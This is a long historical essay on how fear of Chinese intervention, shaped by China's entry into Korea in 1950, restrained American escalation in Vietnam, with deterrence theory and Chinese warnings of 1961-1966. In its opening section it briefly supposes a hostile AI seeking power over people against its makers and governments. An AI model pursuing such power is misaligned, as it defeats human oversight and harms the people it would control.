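# Fear of Chinese intervention as a limit on American escalation in Vietnam

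## The war, the outside power and how deterrence works

The United States was far stronger than communist North Vietnam, its main opponent in the Vietnam War, but it still limited how it fought. Between 1964 and 1968, President Lyndon Johnson sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to South Vietnam, but he never invaded the North and increased the bombing there only gradually. One reason was fear of China. Chinese troops had entered the Korean War in 1950 against an American-led army, and Johnson and his advisers worried that invading North Vietnam, or bombing heavily near the Chinese border, would bring them in again. Historians disagree about how much that fear explains, since Johnson had other reasons to hold back, several of them domestic. The episode also bears on the newer question of whether anything comparable could restrain a hostile AI that faced no rival able to deter it. A hostile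 AI here means a system, or many copies of one, that seeks power over people against the will of its makers and of governments.

### Two Vietnams

A conference at Geneva in July 1954 ended eight years of war between France, the colonial power, and the Democratic Republic of Vietnam (DRV), the communist state led by Ho Chi Minh. Under the *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954), the two armies withdrew to opposite sides of a "provisional military demarcation line", with the communist forces to the north. The line lay at the 17th parallel, which the historian Edwin Moïse places a little north of the city of Hue. *The Final Declarations of the Geneva Conference July 21, 1954* (1954) stated that the line was not a political or territorial boundary, and set July 1956 for elections to choose one government for the whole country. Ngo Dinh Diem, who governed the South from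 Saigon, refused to hold the elections, arguing that no vote in the communist North could be free, and they never took place.

Hanoi gave up a good deal at Geneva, including large areas of central and southern Vietnam that its forces already held. *The Geneva Conference of 1954* (2024), a chapter in the Cambridge history of the war, cites the historian Pierre Asselin and attributes this partly to the DRV leaders' doubt that they could impose better terms without provoking American intervention or losing Chinese and Soviet goodwill. Ten years later, the United States was the side worried that an outside power, China, would intervene.

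Geography explains much of their worry. North Vietnam shared a border with China, less than a hundred miles from Hanoi, while South Vietnam did not touch China. American troops could fight in the South without coming near Chinese soil, but an advance north from the 17th parallel would take them toward it. Hanoi ran the network of tracks that Americans called the Ho Chi Minh Trail through Laos, which lay to the west of both Vietnams.

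Hanoi had left at least 50,000 party members and soldiers in the South after 1954, and by mid-1957 they were attacking military posts and assassinating local officials. Historians dispute how far the northern leadership controlled this first phase. Nguyen (2012), in *Hanoi's War*, describes Le Duan, then the party's senior man in the South, stoking the revolt to force his reluctant comrades in the North into war. Elliott, in *The Origins of the Insurgency in South Vietnam*, finds that the senior leaders consistently failed to steer events as they wanted. What followed is much less in doubt. The party approved armed struggle in early 1959, and by the end of 1963 it had sent more than 40,000 soldiers south. The insurgents, whom Americans called the Vietcong, fought under a National Liberation Front that presented itself as independent but took its direction from Hanoi.

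American presidents backed Saigon with money, weapons and advisers. They feared that a communist victory there would spread communism to neighboring countries and, increasingly, that it would damage the credibility of American promises elsewhere. After a coup killed Diem in November 1963, South Vietnam went through a string of weak governments, and its war effort nearly collapsed. By early 1965, Johnson had to choose between a much larger American war and some form of withdrawal. He chose the larger war, though Logevall (2004) argues in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* that he was freer to withdraw than he believed. The first combat battalions landed near Danang in March, and by mid-May there were 47,000 American troops in the country.

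Three civilians inherited from President Kennedy most influenced Johnson's decisions: Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense; Dean Rusk, the secretary of state; and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to fight the war more aggressively. As early as January 1964, they urged McNamara to make victory the goal, and to bomb the North and mine its ports, according to Kort's *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968* (2017). In Hanoi, Ho Chi Minh remained the public face of the state, but Le Duan, by then head of the party, held more power. Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Communist Party, made China's decisions, with Zhou Enlai, the premier, as his chief diplomat. China and the Soviet Union, by then open rivals, both armed North Vietnam.

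The main events run as follows.

- **January 1950.** China becomes the first state to recognize the DRV, and soon sends it weapons and military advisers.
- **October 1950.** Chinese troops enter the Korean War.
- **July 1954.** The Geneva agreements split Vietnam at the 17th parallel.
- **Early 1959.** Hanoi's leaders approve armed struggle in the South.
- **May 1963.** Liu Shaoqi, a senior Chinese leader, promises Hanoi that China will defend the North against an American invasion.
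- **November 1963.** South Vietnamese officers overthrow and kill Diem. Three weeks later an assassin kills Kennedy, and Johnson becomes president.
- **August 1964.** After an incident between North Vietnamese boats and an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin, Johnson orders the first air strikes on the North, and Congress gives him broad authority to use force.
- **February–March 1965.** Vietcong attacks kill 32 Americans. Johnson orders Rolling Thunder, the sustained bombing of the North, and the first combat troops land.
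- **Summer 1965.** Chinese anti-aircraft and engineering troops begin to arrive in North Vietnam. In late July Johnson agrees to send another 100,000 Americans to the South by the end of the year.
- **January 1968.** Communist forces attack cities across the South in the Tet Offensive.
- **October 31, 1968.** Johnson announces the end of Rolling Thunder. The halt took effect the next day, so some histories date it to November.
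- **February 1972.** President Richard Nixon visits China.
- **May 1972.** Nixon orders the mining of North Vietnam's ports, alongside a new bombing campaign.
- **December 1972.** American aircraft carry out the "Christmas bombing" of the North.
- **January 1973.** The Paris Agreement ends the American war. The last American combat troops leave in March.

### Deterrence on someone else's behalf

Deterrence means preventing an action by making an opponent expect to lose more than he would gain from it. Defense Priorities, a Washington research group, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces the opponent that the action will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces him that the harm he suffers will outweigh whatever he wins. A Chinese army in Vietnam could have done both, by repelling an invasion and by drawing the United States into a far larger war.

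Strategists call deterring an attack on another state extended deterrence. The threats it relies on are harder to believe than threats made in self-defense. The economist Thomas Schelling's rough rule, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *Nations have been known to bluff*, is that a threat to fight for one's own homeland is credible even if nobody states it, but a threat to fight for anything abroad has to be made credible. States do this largely through signals, which are statements, messages or troop movements that tell an opponent what they will do. An opponent may discount words but has more reason to take troop movements seriously, because they require resources.

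Escalation is an increase in the force, area or aims of a war, and a limited war is one in which at least one side deliberately holds some of these down. Vietnam was a limited war for the Americans but hardly one for Hanoi. According to Kort, American and allied aircraft dropped about eight million tons of bombs on Indochina. About half fell on South Vietnam, which the United States was defending, and only some 880,000 tons fell on North Vietnam.

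Deterrence can also hold at one point and fail at another. A paper by RAND, the American research institute, describes a series of thresholds, at each of which an opponent either has or lacks an incentive to go further. In Vietnam, China did not deter the bombing of the North, but it may have deterred an invasion.

*What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018) examined 39 cases of extended deterrence since 1945, in which the United States tried to protect another country. It identified the would-be attacker's motivation as the first variable and in some ways the decisive one, because weakly motivated attackers are easy to deter while intensely motivated ones can be impossible to deter. Clarity came second. The study found no failure in which the United States had been entirely clear about its interests and intentions. The United States was the deterring power in every case, so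 applying the findings to Vietnam, where it was the side to be deterred, is an analogy. The findings still suggest examining how badly Washington wanted to invade and how plainly Beijing said what it would do.

### Gain, loss and the chance of intervention

The reasoning of a government that fears a third party (a power outside the war whose entry would change it) comes down to one comparison. A step is worth taking only if its expected gain exceeds the probability that the third party enters times the loss if it does:

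gain > probability of entry × loss from entry

Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that an American landing in North Vietnam would bring a gain of 10, and that war with China would bring a loss of 200. At a 2% chance of Chinese entry the expected loss is 4, and the landing looks worthwhile. At 10% the expected loss is 20, and it does not. The two sides balance at 10 divided by 200, or 5%, so any probability above 5% is enough to deter. (This counts the gain as secure even if China enters. If Chinese entry would wipe it out as well, the threshold falls slightly, to 10 divided by 210, or about 4.8%.)

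A president could therefore think it 90% likely that China would stay out and still be right to cancel the landing. The threshold also depends on how much better the step would be than not taking it. Logevall shows that Johnson and his advisers privately doubted that bombing would make Hanoi give up. The less they expected to gain from a bigger war, the smaller the risk of Chinese intervention needed to rule it out. Pessimism about Vietnam and fear of China were both reasons for restraint, so it is difficult to say how much of the restraint each explains.

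The rule also shows how a weaker power can deter a stronger one, because it does not depend on who would win. The United States might have beaten China in an all-out war and still have lost 200 for a prize worth 10. In the passage that Isegoria quotes, Schelling gives the example of a pedestrian who steps into the road against the light and makes a truck stop. The driver does not want a collision, even though the pedestrian would fare much worse.

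China's own losses in such a war matter only indirectly, by affecting how likely its intervention seems. If fighting would be ruinous for China, American leaders may doubt that it would fight. Daniel Ellsberg, who by late 1964 was working in the Pentagon as officials there planned a wider war, had analyzed this problem in a 1959 lecture that RAND reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). Carrying out a threat usually hurts the one who made it, so every threat is somewhat implausible. Ellsberg listed four remedies: making an irrevocable commitment, staking something that would be forfeited by backing down, leaving the other side unsure what would be rational for the threatener, and appearing irrational. With a threshold as low as 5%, the threat only has to be plausible enough that American leaders can't easily dismiss it.

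Ellsberg also stressed that the payoffs and risks in such a calculation are subjective. A president is restrained by his own estimate of the probability, which may be far from the true one.

### Three claims

"Fear of China limited the American war" runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. American leaders feared that China would enter the war.
2. The fear changed what they did.
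3. The fear was well founded.

The first is the easiest to support, because people tend to mention what they fear. In February 1964 Johnson remarked that sending in the marines could leave the country "tied down in a Third World War or another Korea action". The remark is good evidence of what was on his mind, but it does not establish that he would have acted differently had China not existed.

Evidence for the second claim has to come from decisions, preferably ones where the other motives for restraint were weak or favored a different choice. Gradual escalation alone proves little, since several motives could explain it equally well. Lin (2004) argues in *China and the Escalation of the Vietnam War* that the possibility of Chinese intervention shaped the gradual strategy of early 1965. Kort accepts this as one of two reasons, alongside Johnson's wish to protect his domestic program. Logevall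 grants that Johnson may well have believed a quiet, gradual war was less likely to bring in China, but thinks it very likely that he also wanted to avoid a public debate he might lose. Citing China doesn't prove that fear of China drove a decision either, since an official who had already decided against an invasion could cite it as a respectable reason.

The third claim is about Beijing, so American memoranda cannot settle it. The outcome cannot settle it either, because the United States never invaded and nobody saw what China would have done. The Chinese record is mixed. China sent more than 320,000 troops to North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968 to man anti-aircraft guns and repair railways and roads, but Logevall describes its leaders as anxious to avoid a direct fight with the United States. Under the gain-and-loss rule, the fear could be well founded even if China was unlikely to fight.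 With the invented numbers above, an actual chance of one in ten would have been twice what was needed to justify the fear.

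## Korea in 1950, when a Chinese warning was not believed

In the autumn of 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned that China would fight if American troops entered North Korea. President Harry Truman sent them in anyway, and by December they were in full retreat from a Chinese army. Some of the officials who had handled that warning were still in government when Johnson had to judge new Chinese warnings about Vietnam.

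Korea, too, had a communist North and an anti-communist South, with the border at the 38th parallel. The North invaded on June 25, 1950, and by August it had driven the South Korean and American forces into a pocket around the port of Pusan. The United States led the defense in the name of the United Nations, with General Douglas MacArthur in command. On September 15 MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines. The invading army collapsed, and Washington had to choose between stopping at the parallel and going on to unify the country.

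American officials knew about the danger from China. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) uses American archives to show that, between early July and late August, successive drafts of one National Security Council paper went from barely discussing Chinese intervention to calling it a "strong" possibility. On September 8 the CIA counted 210,000 Chinese troops in Manchuria, the region across the Yalu River from North Korea. But the Joint Chiefs and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought that a North Korean army left intact would invade again. On September 27 Truman authorized MacArthur to cross the 38th parallel, provided that neither the Soviet Union nor China had intervened or was expected to.

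### The warning

South Korean units crossed the parallel on October 1. The same day, Zhou publicly declared that China would not stand idle if "imperialism" invaded its neighbor, as China Mail's *China Not to Allow Invasion of Neighbour* (1950) reported from Hong Kong. Late on the night of October 2, he called in K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador, because the United States had no embassy in Beijing. In the version that reached Washington, according to Webb's *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1950), China would send troops to defend North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did.

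Zhou's own words were looser. In the Chinese text, which the Wilson Center published as *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), he says that China cannot sit by if American troops cross, and that it *yao guan*, roughly "will take charge of it". He mentions only American troops, so the exemption for South Koreans is implied. Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, while his government would need eighteen to act. Zhou answered that this was the Americans' affair. To heed the warning, Truman would have had to reverse an order he had given nearly a week earlier.

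### Why Washington discounted it

The CIA told Truman that India was biased against American policy in Korea, and many in the State Department had little faith in Panikkar. American officials also had few ways to check what he said. When American diplomats asked in Stockholm, the Swedish foreign ministry replied that the Indian envoy was the only one in Beijing with more than formal contacts, as Butterworth (1950) reported in *The Ambassador in Sweden (Butterworth) to the Secretary of State*.

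The threat itself also looked implausible. China had just emerged from a long civil war, it had hardly any air force, and its industry in Manchuria was exposed to American bombers. On October 12 the CIA judged that the best moment for intervention had passed, since Chinese troops could have had the most effect in the summer, when the defenders were stuck at Pusan. Acheson thought it would be "sheer madness" for China to intervene now. Ovodenko calls this mirror-imaging, because American officials assumed Beijing would weigh the same costs as they did and reach the same conclusion. They also assumed Beijing would believe their assurances that they had no designs on China. But in June Truman had put the Seventh Fleet between the mainland and Taiwan, where the defeated Chinese Nationalists held out, and American aircraft had since hit towns in Manchuria, by accident according to Washington.

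Most of these officials also thought the Soviet Union controlled China. The Soviets had protested only mildly when American planes attacked a Soviet airfield, so the officials inferred that Moscow did not want a general war and would not push China into one.

Some American officials urged caution. The State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs, under O. Edmund Clubb, wrote on October 3 that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on Korea in the same department, thought it probably was a bluff but advised sending only South Korean troops north, which Zhou's reported terms allowed. From Moscow, Ambassador Kirk (1950) also judged that China was probably bluffing but added that "prudence is indicated". Ovodenko's main correction to older accounts is that official concern rose through September and early October, though it did not rise enough to change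 the policy.

On October 15 Truman flew to Wake Island and asked MacArthur about the chances of Chinese or Soviet intervention. MacArthur answered that the time for it had passed, that China could get no more than 50,000 or 60,000 men across the Yalu, and that without air cover they would be "slaughtered". Truman wrote in a note of November 25, reproduced by Teaching American History as *Memorandum Regarding October 15 Meeting with MacArthur* (1950), that MacArthur had assured him the Chinese would not attack. But according to the historian Edwin Simmons, in an interview at the National Security Archive, MacArthur maintained that he had only predicted a slaughter if they tried.

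The risk of continuing the advance depended on how much damage Chinese entry would do as well as on how likely it was, and Washington underestimated both. On October 9 the Joint Chiefs had told MacArthur that if the Chinese came in, he should keep fighting as long as he had a reasonable chance of success. If officials expected to defeat a Chinese force, even a fairly high probability of Chinese entry gave them no reason to stop.

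### The first attacks, the lull and the retreat

Chinese divisions began secretly crossing the Yalu in mid-October. On October 25 they attacked the South Korean 1st Division, which took the first Chinese prisoners of the war. On the night of November 1 a full Chinese division mauled an American cavalry regiment near Unsan, and General Walton Walker pulled his Eighth Army back behind the Chongchon River. Then the Chinese withdrew into the mountains.

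MacArthur's intelligence chief, General Charles Willoughby, reported on November 2 that 16,500 Chinese had entered Korea. The Army's official history, reproduced on Korean War Online as *The Chinese Take a Hand*, puts the number at about 80,000 by then, and later histories that draw on Chinese records put it much higher. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained that the Chinese action fitted none of the patterns they had planned for, because it was too large to be a gesture but too small to be a war. The officer who managed MacArthur's replacement troops was gloomier and expected casualties to get worse. Battle casualties had already jumped from 40 a day in October to 326 a day in the first week of November.

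For almost three weeks little happened. China probably meant these first attacks as a warning, as Walton (2002) argues in *Washington Deterred*, but the Americans did not halt for long. Willoughby reported on November 10 that Chinese forces were gathering near the Changjin reservoir, in the eastern mountains, and the next day the American commander there ordered his Marines north again. At a Pentagon meeting on November 21, recorded in the State Department's *Situation in Korea* (1950), the deputy secretary of defense noted that MacArthur had sent nothing to suggest he could not carry out his mission. On November 22 the British envoy in Beijing suggested a demilitarized zone in North Korea, according to *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Holmes) to the Secretary of State* (Holmes, 1950). The Chinese vice foreign minister asked whether the envoy was speaking officially, which he was not.

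MacArthur opened his final offensive on November 24, and the Chinese struck back the next night. By most later counts they had more than 300,000 men in Korea, while the Americans had estimated about 70,000 at most. By mid-December the Eighth Army had fallen back some 120 miles to the 38th parallel. In early January it gave up Seoul and stopped near the 37th, nearly 200 miles from where it had started. At the Changjin reservoir the Americans and their allies had about 10,500 battle casualties, or nearly 18,000 casualties counting frostbite and illness. The Chinese lost perhaps a quarter of their force by the end of the year, many of them to the cold.

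The front settled near the old border in 1951, and the war went on until July 1953. About 36,600 Americans died in it, most of them after China entered. Chinese counts of China's dead range from about 180,000 to just under 200,000, while some Western estimates are 400,000 or more.

### Would stopping sooner have kept China out?

Zhou's warning was clearer than most, but China backed it with no sacrifice or risk that Americans could see. Visible preparations would have made the threat more believable but given away the surprise that a weaker army needed, and China mostly chose surprise. Reports from late September described Chinese soldiers crossing at night in civilian clothes, with orders to answer in Korean if captured. Such measures helped China win the first battles but did nothing to prevent the fighting.

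Historians disagree about whether the United States could still have kept China out, and the answer depends partly on where American forces would have stopped. Allen Whiting, in *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960), worked largely from public statements and saw China's intervention as a defensive decision made after its warnings had failed. On that reading, American restraint had a real chance of keeping China out. Chen (1994), in *China's Road to the Korean War*, had Chinese documents that Whiting lacked. He argues that Mao was leaning toward war before any American crossed the parallel, and that he wanted not only a safe border but also a victory that would raise China's standing and advance its revolution at home. Thomas Christensen, who studied Mao's telegrams of that October, takes a position between them. He thinks a halt at the parallel might have avoided war with China, but a halt farther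 north, at the narrow neck of the peninsula, probably would not have, because Mao planned to build up his forces behind a defensive line and attack later.

The dates support Christensen on the second point. On October 13, Mao (1950) reported in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* that the Politburo favored entering the war, starting with attacks on the weaker South Korean troops. The Americans were still far from the Yalu. By the time a halt short of the river came under discussion in November, the Chinese army was already in Korea. Stopping then might have spared MacArthur's men a disaster without keeping China out of the war.

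It is harder to say whether a halt at the parallel would have been enough. According to Soviet records that Alexandre Mansourov published in the 1990s, Mao told Stalin at almost the same time as Zhou's talk with Panikkar that China would rather not send troops for now. This suggests that China did not yet have a settled plan for war. The officials who suspected a bluff were therefore not foolish, though they were wrong about what China would do two weeks later.

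### Korea as a guide to Vietnam

The warning quickly became a precedent. In February 1951, Penfield (1951) reported from London that British officials were uneasy about a new statement from Zhou. They wondered whether he "may really mean what he says" this time too, and whether Chinese troops might now appear in Indochina.

Some of President Johnson's advisers in the mid-1960s had assessed the Chinese threat themselves in 1950. Dean Rusk, now secretary of state, had been an assistant secretary in October 1950, when he called a Chinese declaration of war improbable. U. Alexis Johnson, now deputy ambassador in Saigon, had advised against treating the Chinese warning as a bluff. In July 1965 the president reminded his generals that MacArthur had not expected the Chinese either. Wawro writes in *LBJ's Flawed Plan* that Korea was foremost in Johnson's mind that year for two reasons: China might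 come in again, and the Korean War had ruined Truman's presidency. Both were reasons to keep the war small, and the second would have applied even if Johnson had thought Chinese entry unlikely.

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) is the fullest attempt to show that such memories influenced decisions in their own right. Khong argues that policymakers use analogies to judge what sort of situation they are in, how much is at stake and what to do, and also whether a given course is likely to succeed, whether it is right and what its dangers are. The Korean analogy made Vietnam look like another northern attack on a southern neighbor, one that American troops had beaten back before with bearable losses. That favored intervention, but the analogy also brought to mind the Yalu, where an attempt to destroy the northern regime had brought in China. A policymaker who drew both lessons would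 fight for the South and press the North without threatening to conquer it, which is close to what Johnson did.

A match like that proves little by itself, since officials often cite history to defend what they have already decided. Khong therefore looks at the three options Johnson's advisers compared in November 1964: carrying on as before, a fast and heavy bombing campaign, and a slower one that left room for talks. A general wish to contain communism could justify either campaign, but Khong argues that fear of another Chinese intervention explains why the advisers preferred the slower one. He does the same for the troop decisions of July 1965, then uses internal records and interviews with former officials to check whether they reasoned this way. They invoked Korea in closed meetings and private papers, where they were not trying to persuade the public.

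The main objection is that people also use analogies to persuade and justify in private. An official who wants a colleague's support may well pick the example that suits him. China also bordered North Vietnam, had a very large army and had promised Hanoi help, so an official could have feared intervention without thinking of Korea. The slower bombing also suited Johnson's wish to avoid a public debate. Khong's test is better at ruling out containment as a full explanation than at separating the memory of Korea from these other motives.

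Still, the memory of Korea probably did make Chinese intervention seem more likely and more dangerous than Washington had judged it in 1950. An adviser who remembered being told in October 1950 that China was unlikely to enter the war might not be reassured by hearing the same thing again, and he would no longer assume that Chinese troops would be slaughtered if they did enter.

### How alike were the two settings?

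George Ball, the under secretary of state and the administration's main skeptic, attacked the comparison with Korea in a long memorandum of October 1964. South Korea had a stable government, he wrote, and its people were willing to fight. The UN had authorized the war and other countries had sent troops. The enemy had marched across a recognized border, whereas South Vietnam faced an insurgency that Hanoi fed by slow infiltration. These are good points, but they concern the part of the analogy that favored intervention, not whether China would see an American army in North Vietnam as it had seen one near the Yalu.

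Walton accepts that American officials were right to consider Chinese intervention, but he thinks Johnson and McNamara missed how much the circumstances had changed. Most of the contrasts below are his.

| | Korea, 1950 | Vietnam, mid-1960s |
|---|---|---|
| What lay near the border | Manchuria's industry, with Beijing about 400 air miles away | No major political or industrial center |
| Terrain and supply | A peninsula with sea on both sides, joined to China's industrial northeast | Forested mountains and a long open border with Laos; few routes from China, all exposed to air attack |
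| Soviet backing | A new alliance that protected China's northern border | An open quarrel, with the northern border itself a worry |
| Chinese army | Many veterans of the civil war, lightly armed | Mostly conscripts without combat experience, somewhat better armed; ranks abolished in 1965 |
| China at home | A regime about a year old, afraid for its survival | A secure regime recovering from famine, then in turmoil from 1966 |

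The first row is the strongest. In 1950 Mao could plausibly fear a pincer movement, with the Americans advancing from Korea while the Nationalists landed from Taiwan. Zhou told an American visitor in 1972 that the leadership had feared this. North Vietnam would have been a poor base for an advance on Beijing. The loss of Soviet protection is also a real change, because it left China with a second front to guard.

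The rows about Chinese weakness deserve more suspicion. Walton argues that China's army was in such poor condition, with such poor supply lines, that it would have been unlikely to intervene and unlikely to decide the war if it had. The CIA reasoned similarly in October 1950, when China was exhausted, short of aircraft and vulnerable to bombing, but China intervened anyway. Johnson's advisers knew that history, so a list of Chinese weaknesses could not have reassured them much. Walton also concedes that energetic action against North Vietnam would have carried "a substantial possibility" of war with China.

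## China's warnings over Vietnam and how Washington read them, 1961–1966

China issued dozens of warnings over Vietnam in five years, most of them too vague to commit it to anything. In 1950, over Korea, it had given one clear warning, late and through an ambassador Washington distrusted. The CIA analyst Cohen (1965) collected the Vietnam warnings in a secret paper dated June 9, 1965, *The Sino-Vietnamese Effort to Limit American Actions in the Vietnam War*. He searched broadcasts, editorials and private remarks to foreigners for any commitment to use the Chinese army, and found almost none from before the middle of 1964.

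### Vague formulas, 1961–1964

In June 1961 Zhou Enlai told visitors from Hanoi that China "cannot be indifferent" to American actions in South Vietnam. That October a Beijing broadcast about American plans to send troops said only that the "heroic people of South Vietnam" would respond. Lin Biao, the defense minister, went further in December, writing to Hanoi of "joint efforts" by the two sides to defend "our separate countries". Even his wording could mean that each army would guard its own side of the border, and no Chinese leader repeated it. When the United States set up a full military command in Saigon in February 1962, the Chinese government called it a direct threat to North Vietnam but only an indirect one to China.

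By early 1964 the American press was reporting talk in Washington of bombing the North, and Hanoi tried to use China's strength to deter an attack. In January the Vietnamese party journal *Hoc Tap* warned that an American invasion force would have to cope with China as well as North Vietnam. The Chinese press reprinted the article without that passage. Liu Shaoqi had privately promised Hanoi protection against invasion the year before, so China was probably more reluctant to commit itself publicly than to help.

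China's statements grew bolder that summer, though its leaders sometimes softened their wording afterward. On July 6 the foreign minister, Chen Yi, wrote that China could not look on "with folded arms" in the face of "any aggression" against North Vietnam. By the end of the month, Chinese statements had dropped the word "any". Cohen thought the leaders had realized that the word committed them to respond to an air raid as well as an invasion. On July 19 the government declared that China had not sent a single soldier to Indochina, but that "there is a limit to everything".

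Later in July Chen Yi told an Austrian journalist that China did not want a war in Southeast Asia and would feel threatened only if the Americans attacked North Vietnam. In that case, he said, "we would intervene". This was the first time a Chinese leader had publicly discussed specific conditions for intervention. Chen Yi did not say whether bombing counted as an attack, but Cohen inferred from the context that he meant a ground attack. Events over the next few weeks supported that reading.

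### After the first air strikes

On August 5, 1964, American aircraft bombed North Vietnam for the first time. A day later, the Chinese government declared that aggression against North Vietnam "means aggression against China" and that the Chinese people would not sit idly by "without lending a helping hand". Under the statement, North Vietnam had a right to fight, but other countries had only a right to assist. Within days, North Vietnamese pilots trained in China flew home with their first jet fighters, but China did not strike back. Li Xiannian, a vice premier, told a Pakistani official that China had been "patient and moderate". In November, a North Vietnamese official complained to a Westerner that the Soviets had done nothing and that the Chinese had only talked.

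Mao was even more cautious. On January 9, 1965, he told the American journalist Edgar Snow that China would fight only if the United States attacked China, and that the Vietnamese could cope with their own situation. Taken literally, this withdrew Chen Yi's warning of the previous July, because Mao did not include an attack on North Vietnam as a reason for China to fight. Johnson's advisers had been planning a longer bombing campaign since November, so the interview did not cause it, though it is very unlikely to have discouraged them.

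The raids resumed on February 7. Two days later the Chinese government again claimed the right to assist North Vietnam, and added that how it used the right was "our own affair". The *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, said that China was waiting for the Americans "in battle array". Soon after the raids, the Chinese foreign ministry arranged for a correspondent from a French news agency to visit the Vietnamese border. An official in Kunming told him that the trip was meant to show that China was not preparing to intervene directly. The correspondent saw no military activity at the border and told American officials so. Cohen thought this was the purpose of the visit.

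China wanted to protect North Vietnam without being attacked itself. It had to look ready to fight, but massing an army on the border might have tempted the Americans to bomb Chinese bases first. American officials had been talking of "hot pursuit" into China and of denying it any sanctuary. Cohen concluded that by March China cared more about keeping American bombs off its own territory than about stopping the raids on North Vietnam. Zhou reportedly told the Algerian leader Ahmed Ben Bella that month that he was convinced the United States would bomb China.

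Beijing also pressed Hanoi to do more of the fighting itself. A Chinese statement of February 13 said that North Vietnam now had the right to strike back at the South. Hanoi's media carried the full text, but its news agency left that claim out of its summary. Cohen read the statement as a call for a large-scale attack across the 17th parallel, which Hanoi feared would bring massive bombing of the whole country. Both allies were publicizing what the other might do to the Americans, and both cut the other's version when it became too specific.

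### A ground invasion as the condition

In the spring of 1965 Chinese officials became much more specific, mostly in private. On March 25 the *People's Daily* said that China was ready to send men to fight in the South whenever the South Vietnamese people wanted them. The insurgents had asked for weapons but not for men, so the offer did not yet require China to do anything. The same day, sources in Beijing told a Japanese correspondent that it was not yet time to send Chinese troops, and that China would intervene only if American ground forces seemed likely to sweep through all of Vietnam, including the North.

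In early April Zhou told Ne Win, the ruler of Burma, that an American ground attack on the North would be reason enough for China to fight. In mid-April he told Prince Sihanouk of Cambodia that China would send no troops to North Vietnam as long as American and South Vietnamese troops stayed below the 17th parallel. China did send troops that summer, to repair railways and man anti-aircraft guns, so either Zhou had meant only ground combat troops or he changed his mind.

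Luo Ruiqing, the army's chief of staff, wrote in an article of May 10 that China would not attack unless it was attacked, but would then certainly counterattack. Two days later a Chinese trade official told a Japanese businessman that China would return a punch only after being hit.

In these messages, China warned the Americans against one action but implied that others were fairly safe. They could send more troops to the South and keep bombing the North without having to fight the Chinese army. Cohen noted that these reassurances served China's declared purpose badly, since China gave them just when it seemed most eager to stop the bombing.

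### Zhou's message to Johnson

Zhou also tried to send Johnson a message. On April 2, in Karachi, he gave it to Mohammad Ayub Khan, the president of Pakistan, who was due in Washington later that month. In mid-April Johnson postponed the visit because he was unhappy with Ayub's friendship with Beijing and criticism of the war, so Ayub could not deliver the message in person. Zhou repeated it to the Indonesian foreign minister, Subandrio, on May 28. On May 31 Chen Yi called in Donald Hopson, the British chargé d'affaires in Beijing, and asked Britain to pass it on. The British did so within days, about two months after Zhou gave it to Ayub.

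As Hopson received it, the message had four points:

1. China will not provoke a war with the United States.
2. China means what it says.
3. China is prepared.
4. If the United States bombs China, that will mean war, and the war will have no limits.

Zhou meant the first point to reassure Washington and the next two to make the fourth credible. In the fourth, he warned the Americans that they could not fight a separate air war, using their superior bombers while China's larger army stood aside. None of the points mentioned an invasion of North Vietnam. Washington learned of that condition through the other conversations that spring.

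The delay may have mattered, because Zhou's message was still on its way when the American intelligence agencies considered a question it bore directly on. On April 28 they estimated how China would react if the United States bombed Chinese territory, after Chinese fighters had intercepted American aircraft over North Vietnam. Most of the agencies saw "almost an even chance" that China would break off the air battle and turn to politics, according to a 1969 review by the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) of its own wartime work, published by the National Security Archive as *Trial by Force*.

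In *Reading and Warning the Likely Enemy* (2005), James Hershberg and Chen Jian reconstructed the episode from Chinese and Western records. They argue that China was deliberately trying to avoid a repeat of 1950, when its warnings over Korea failed. Zhou gave the message to several intermediaries, and the one who finally got it through represented Britain, America's closest ally. In the spring of 1966 he gave a longer version of the four points to a Pakistani newspaper, and the *People's Daily* printed them that May, which made them hard for China to back away from.

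### Cohen's test of a strong warning

Cohen argued that a warning is strong to the extent that it publicly commits a country to a precise military action and closes off its avenues of retreat. He thought fierce adjectives and reminders of past wars added nothing, so China's frequent references to Korea did not impress him. A vague warning leaves a country room to maneuver but is less credible, though it can still be strong if troops are visibly in position to carry it out.

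By this test China had made one fairly definite threat. Cohen found that Chinese ground forces would enter the war if two conditions were both met: the United States moved large ground forces across the 17th parallel, and North Vietnam could not handle them and asked for help. Chinese leaders had also promised to counterattack if China was attacked, but they had not said whether air strikes on China would bring their army into Vietnam or only their own fighters and anti-aircraft guns into action.

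Cohen thought this pattern exposed a weakness, since the Chinese commitment was "most nearly explicit on the development least likely to occur". He argued that bold words about an invasion carried little risk because nobody expected one, while China had in effect conceded that it could do nothing about the bombing already under way. His judgment is hard to fault on the bombing but less convincing on the invasion, because he did not ask whether an invasion was unlikely partly because the Americans expected China to respond to it. If they did, China gave its clearest warning about the action it had the best chance of deterring.

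But even the threat about an invasion failed half of Cohen's test, because under the second condition China's leaders could avoid intervening by deciding that Hanoi was coping or had not asked for help in the right terms.

Cohen's paper does not mention the message Chen Yi had given Hopson nine days earlier. The fourth point of that message would have removed much of the ambiguity Cohen found over air strikes on China. It left open where China would fight, but "no limits" suggested more than a few air battles along the border.

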